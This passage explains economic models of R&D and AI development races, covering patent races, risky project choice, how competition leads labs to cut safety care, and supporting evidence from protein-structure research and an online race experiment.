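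If both firms are one step from the end, both pay for two steps to avoid being beaten. Each expects to net 30, for a total of 60, whereas a single firm finishing at the cheaper pace would net 95. A firm that is two or more steps behind gives up, and the leader slows to the cheaper pace. If the leader needs one step and the follower needs two, both choose at random. The follower quits with probability 70% and otherwise takes two steps. The leader takes two steps with probability 60%, because if it always slowed down, the follower would always try to catch it.

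If firms learn of each other's progress twice as often, a follower gives up when it is more than half a step behind. As the delay in learning shrinks to zero, any lead is enough to make the follower give up. Fast detection therefore helps the leader get rid of its rival, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model it helped firms stop together.

When one firm can preempt another, wasteful spending happens mostly while they are nearly level, but the total waste can still be large. In the model with delayed observation, if the firms start level and the race is long enough, the contest to get ahead uses up, on average, all the profit the eventual monopolist would have made. A larger prize makes this contest last longer.

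Firms in these models can choose among only a few levels of effort. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1985) lets firms spend any amount and requires them to complete two equally difficult stages. It proves that the leader spends more than the follower, and that both spend more if the follower catches up.

The pay-as-you-go example, with a prize of 82.5, shows why. If the firms must complete a first stage as hard as the second, each starts by spending about 1.9 a year. When one completes the first stage, it raises its spending to 5.1, because its next success is worth about 45 and wins the prize. Its rival cuts back to 1.0, because a success would only draw it level and is worth about 20. If the rival then catches up, the next success is worth 60 to either firm, and both spend 9. In Grossman and Shapiro's simulations, the new leader typically sped up and its rival slowed down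 after the first success, but other parameter values can produce a different pattern.

Sharing research can make a race more intense and still benefit the firms. In this example, if the leader gave its first-stage result to the follower, both would immediately start spending 9 a year. But the follower would no longer have to repeat the leader's work, and their combined expected payoff would rise from about 40 to 45. Grossman and Shapiro found other cases, with large fixed costs or small prizes, in which sharing early research lowered combined profits because it kept a firm in the race that would otherwise have left.

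Real followers don't always slow down. After the company Celera Genomics entered the race to sequence the human genome in 1998, the publicly funded Human Genome Project brought its target forward from 2005 to 2003. Celera, which had started as the underdog, completed a draft in 2000. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, uses this case and several industry studies to argue against the earlier models. In Grossman and Shapiro's model, a firm's past work counts only when the firm completes a stage, whereas in Doraszelski's it keeps raising the chance of success, so a firm with a lot of knowledge can ease off. The follower eventually works harder than the leader, and spending isn't always highest when the two are level. A leader may therefore slow down because it is relying on past work, not because its rival has given up.

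### Choosing risky research

Firms also choose which projects to pursue. In this part of the theory, a risky project is one that may fail or take much longer than planned, not one that endangers anyone or that only a careless firm would pick.

Klette and de Meza (1986), in *Is the Market Biased Against Risky R&D?*, disputed Dasgupta and Stiglitz's finding that firms may take too little risk in R&D. They showed that in winner-take-all races where the possible invention times are spread symmetrically around their average, firms never take less risk than is socially optimal and may take more.

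Suppose two firms race for the prize of 122.5, which is also the invention's value to society, at the same discount rate as before. Each can choose a project that takes exactly four years or pay 3 more for one that takes either two years or six, with equal chances. The gamble is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both firms take it, although society would be better off if only one did. When the second firm switches to the gamble, its expected prize money rises by 5.0, but 4.1 of that comes from its rival. The invention's expected present value rises by only 0.8, less than the extra cost of 3. The gamble attracts the second firm because finishing very early takes the prize from its rival, while finishing very late often loses it nothing, since the rival has already won.

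A lopsided gamble can have the opposite effect. Suppose the risky project costs nothing extra and has a one-in-four chance of taking one year, but otherwise takes five. The average is still four years. A firm that chooses it against a safe rival will lose three times out of four, and its expected prize money falls from 41 to 28, so both firms choose the safe project. If one firm took the gamble, the invention's expected present value would rise by about 7, because the other firm would still finish in four years if the gamble failed.

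## Why does racing make competitors less careful?

In the patent-race models, a firm decides how much to spend and sometimes what to work on, but not how careful to be. Race-to-the-bottom arguments about AI are largely about care, such as how long a company tests a system before releasing it. A model of that problem has to include care as a separate choice that slows a firm down.

### Cutting care to win

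Suppose two labs race for a prize worth 100, which a disaster would destroy. If both are careful, each has a 50% chance of winning and there is a 10% chance of disaster, so each expects 0.5 × 0.9 × 100 = 45. If only one lab takes less care, its chance of winning rises to 60%. Each lab that takes less care adds 5 percentage points to the risk of disaster.

| A lab's expected payoff | Rival is careful | Rival cuts care |
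|---|---|---|
| Careful | 45 | 34 |
| Cuts care | 51 | 40 |

Taking less care raises a lab's expected payoff by 6 whatever its rival does, so both labs do it. Each then expects 40 instead of the 45 it would expect if both were careful, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. The risk of disaster also doubles, from 10% to 20%. If only one lab takes less care, its careful rival's expected payoff falls by 11, mostly because the rival is less likely to win.

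The labs would accept far more danger than this. If the advantage in winning stays the same, cutting care is the dominant strategy as long as it adds less than 15 percentage points to the risk of disaster. If it adds 14 points per lab, both labs still cut care, even though the chance of disaster is then 38% and each lab's expected payoff is only 31.

Suppose each lab would also lose something of its own in a disaster, such as its existing business. Cutting care adds 5 percentage points of risk, so it stops being worthwhile once 5% of that loss exceeds 6, meaning the loss is more than 120. Care then becomes the dominant strategy. Giving the loser of the race more than about 35% of the prize would have the same effect. Harm to the public is an externality, so however large it is, it doesn't change either lab's choice unless the labs care about it or have to pay for it.

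### Capability minus safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this trade-off for AI. Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 to 1, and has a random capability between 0 and μ. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, which works with probability equal to that team's s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, differences in capability usually decide the race, so a team gains little by cutting safety.

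Suppose all teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing safety below s − Δ. The runner-up's expected payoff would then be less than s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it lets the leader win. Overtaking is therefore not worthwhile if s is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses s = Δ/e, or full safety if Δ is larger than e. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses s = 0.3, and its AI has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

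If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all n teams choose the same safety level s. Lowering safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth es. But it also raises the danger by ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance at s = μ/(en).

These are the chances of disaster when μ = 2:

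| Enmity | Teams | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0% | 12% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0% | 10% | 22% |

Enmity raises the risk because it makes losing worse. Adding teams usually raises it too, because the leader's advantage over the runner-up is smaller in a larger field. In the last two rows, where teams know only their own capability, going from two teams to five instead lowers the risk from 12% to 10%. Weak teams take most of the risks in this case, and five teams are unlikely to all be weak.

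Teams are safest when they don't know where they stand in the race, because cutting safety is dangerous and has only a small chance of deciding who wins. A leader that knows its rival is close has to cut safety a lot to stay ahead. A leader that knows it is far ahead can be fully safe, but no safer than that, so its caution doesn't make up for the cuts made in close races. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that real teams knew almost this little, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. That fits today's companies less well, since they can test one another's products.

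Secrecy has the opposite effect in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because firms there can respond when they see a rival speed up. The teams here choose only once and can use their information only to compete.

The largest risks in the table depend on high enmity. The payoffs in the build-or-pause game (1 for winning, −1 for losing and −9 for disaster) correspond to an enmity of only 0.2, and the highest risk in the table's rows for that level is 22%. Sharing the prize lowers enmity further. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) shows that enmity falls by half if the winner has to donate half of its profits to causes that every team values as highly as its own profits.

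### Racing for a prize worth less than nothing

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race in which each firm divides a fixed amount of resources between safety and speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first. In the model, if the same total is split among more firms, they put more of it into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

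When more than a critical number of firms compete, reaching AGI has a negative expected value even for the winner, yet the firms still race. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three authors work, quotes Dziuda's explanation: "Because other firms are racing." As in the build-or-pause game, a firm that drops out still suffers any disaster the others cause.

Giving every firm more computing power or other resources always brings AGI sooner. If there are fewer firms than the critical number, it also makes AGI safer, because firms put enough of the extra resources into safety, but if there are more, it makes AGI more dangerous. A policy that limits computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with few firms.

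### How much of the danger comes from the contest?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to quantify the harm from racing. Gan models three labs going through a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and customers get the rest. A slower lab has more time for safety research before it reaches each level of capability.

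The labs go faster than would be best for them jointly for two reasons. First, a lab that gets ahead is more likely to win the commercial prize. Second, there is an externality, because a catastrophe destroys what all three labs own but each lab counts only its own loss. Gan compares the race with a common rule that sets the same research share for every lab to maximise their combined payoff.

| | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period (months) | Risk of catastrophe |
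|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Race without the externality | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| Race without the contest | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The top row consists of assumptions. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research. Gan then sets the strength of the contest so that labs choose that share, which means that a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. Gan also assumes that the prize is half of what the labs stand to lose. The benefit of waiting comes from the same scenario, in which strict regulation cuts the risk to 40%. A 12-month pause at the start matches that figure only if a year of safety research removes about 64% of the danger at every later stage. The 69 months and the 6% follow from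 these inputs and would change if safety research were less productive.

The share of the danger that comes from the contest depends on which of the two forces is removed first. Removing the contest closes 91% of the gap in risk between the race and the common rule if it goes first, but only the last 39% if the externality has already been removed. Each force strengthens the other, so neither figure is the true share, and Gan also reports their average, 65%.

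Lowering the assumed risk of the race from 75% to 25% reduces that average to 44%. If the risk is below about 12%, the labs would go faster than Gan assumes even with no contest, because they prefer earlier payoffs and ignore one another's losses. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%, although those figures are not conditional on a fast takeoff. The contest is therefore the main cause of excess speed only if fast development is very dangerous.

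In Gan's model, if every lab has to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, racing labs move all the rest from serving customers to capability research, and the risk falls only from 75% to 54%. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to about 4%. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that sets no limit on speed. In the model, such an agreement can lower the risk but doesn't slow the race.

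One lab's restraint doesn't achieve much either. If a single lab slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. That drop is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it applied to all three labs. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that rivals slow down when one firm credibly commits to more caution, so the effect has the same direction in their model.

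Publishing everything would work better in theory. If every lab shared its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and Gan finds that they would slow to the pace of the common rule. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, teams learn how capable their rivals are but not how to match them. Real labs would probably publish late and keep some findings private, which would restore some of the competition. Foreign rivals could also use whatever they published.

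### Rushed protein structures

There is good evidence from biology that competition makes people less careful. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used the same database of protein structures as in their study of scooped scientists. It contains objective measures of the quality of each team's work, such as the resolution of the experimental data. They estimated each project's scientific potential by predicting its citations from facts known before the work began, such as the protein's type and the number of earlier papers about it.

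They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th. The high-potential structures were about 60% more likely to be in a race (roughly 10% versus 6%). Scientists finished these structures more than two months sooner, but the quality of the structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

The difficulty of working on important proteins seems to explain little of the quality gap. Larger structures are harder to solve, but adjusting for size reduced the gap by only about a tenth. Among projects led by the same scientist, the high-potential ones were still about half a standard deviation worse, so careless scientists choosing popular topics does not fully explain the gap either. The difference in time was no longer statistically significant in that comparison.

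Hill and Stein also looked at structural-genomics groups, which map a wide variety of proteins. These scientists care less about being first and publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, compared with more than four-fifths for other scientists. In these groups, quality fell less steeply as a structure's potential rose, and scientists spent slightly more time, rather than less, on high-potential structures. If difficulty explained the whole pattern, it should have affected both kinds of scientist equally.

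The same comparison shows that fast work isn't always careless. The structural-genomics groups finished more than a year sooner on average, partly because they often didn't write a paper. Their structures were of higher quality on average, though also simpler.

In a survey experiment covering several scientific fields, Hill and Stein randomly varied how competitive a project appeared to be. Researchers who believed a project was very competitive chose to work faster and do fewer quality checks. This supports the view that competition causes the rushing, though people may not behave in a real laboratory as they say they would in a survey.

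Other scientists eventually recovered most of the lost quality by solving the same structures again. Hill and Stein estimate that these repeats, at about $120,000 per structure, have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971. The models of AI races are about disasters that, unlike a rushed structure, nobody could correct later, so the same loss of care would matter much more.

### An AI race in an online experiment

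In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a simplified AI race for money. Two participants acted as rival companies and chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. Safe development moved a company forward by 1 step and unsafe development by 1.5. Unsafe development also paid more in every round, whatever the rival chose. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

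The company that had gone furthest won 100 units, or 50 in a tie. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything, and the chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which it had chosen unsafe development. If it had done so in every round, the chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

Two players who always chose safe development would expect 59 units each. If both always chose unsafe development, each would expect 61 at the lowest risk level, but only 27 at the middle level and 7 at the highest. The players therefore had good reason to avoid an unsafe race at the two higher risk levels.

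Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and they expected people's general attitude to risk to predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. In the main analysis, which covered 338 participants from the second round onwards, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time at both risk levels. The figure was 64% in the 10% version, which the researchers added later, so people responded to the danger, but only a little.

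Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that people copied their rivals. In one of their analyses, the odds of choosing unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had done so in the previous round. The experiment did not vary the rival's moves at random, so this is only an association, but it fits the idea that one careless competitor makes others careless.

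The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players in a pair had just played safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to unsafe development. That result was barely statistically significant, and only in an analysis that accounted for first-round choices. In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose unsafe development.

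The experiment also left out the shared danger in models of AI races, since a setback hurt only the player who took the risk. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much more safely people would have played without one.
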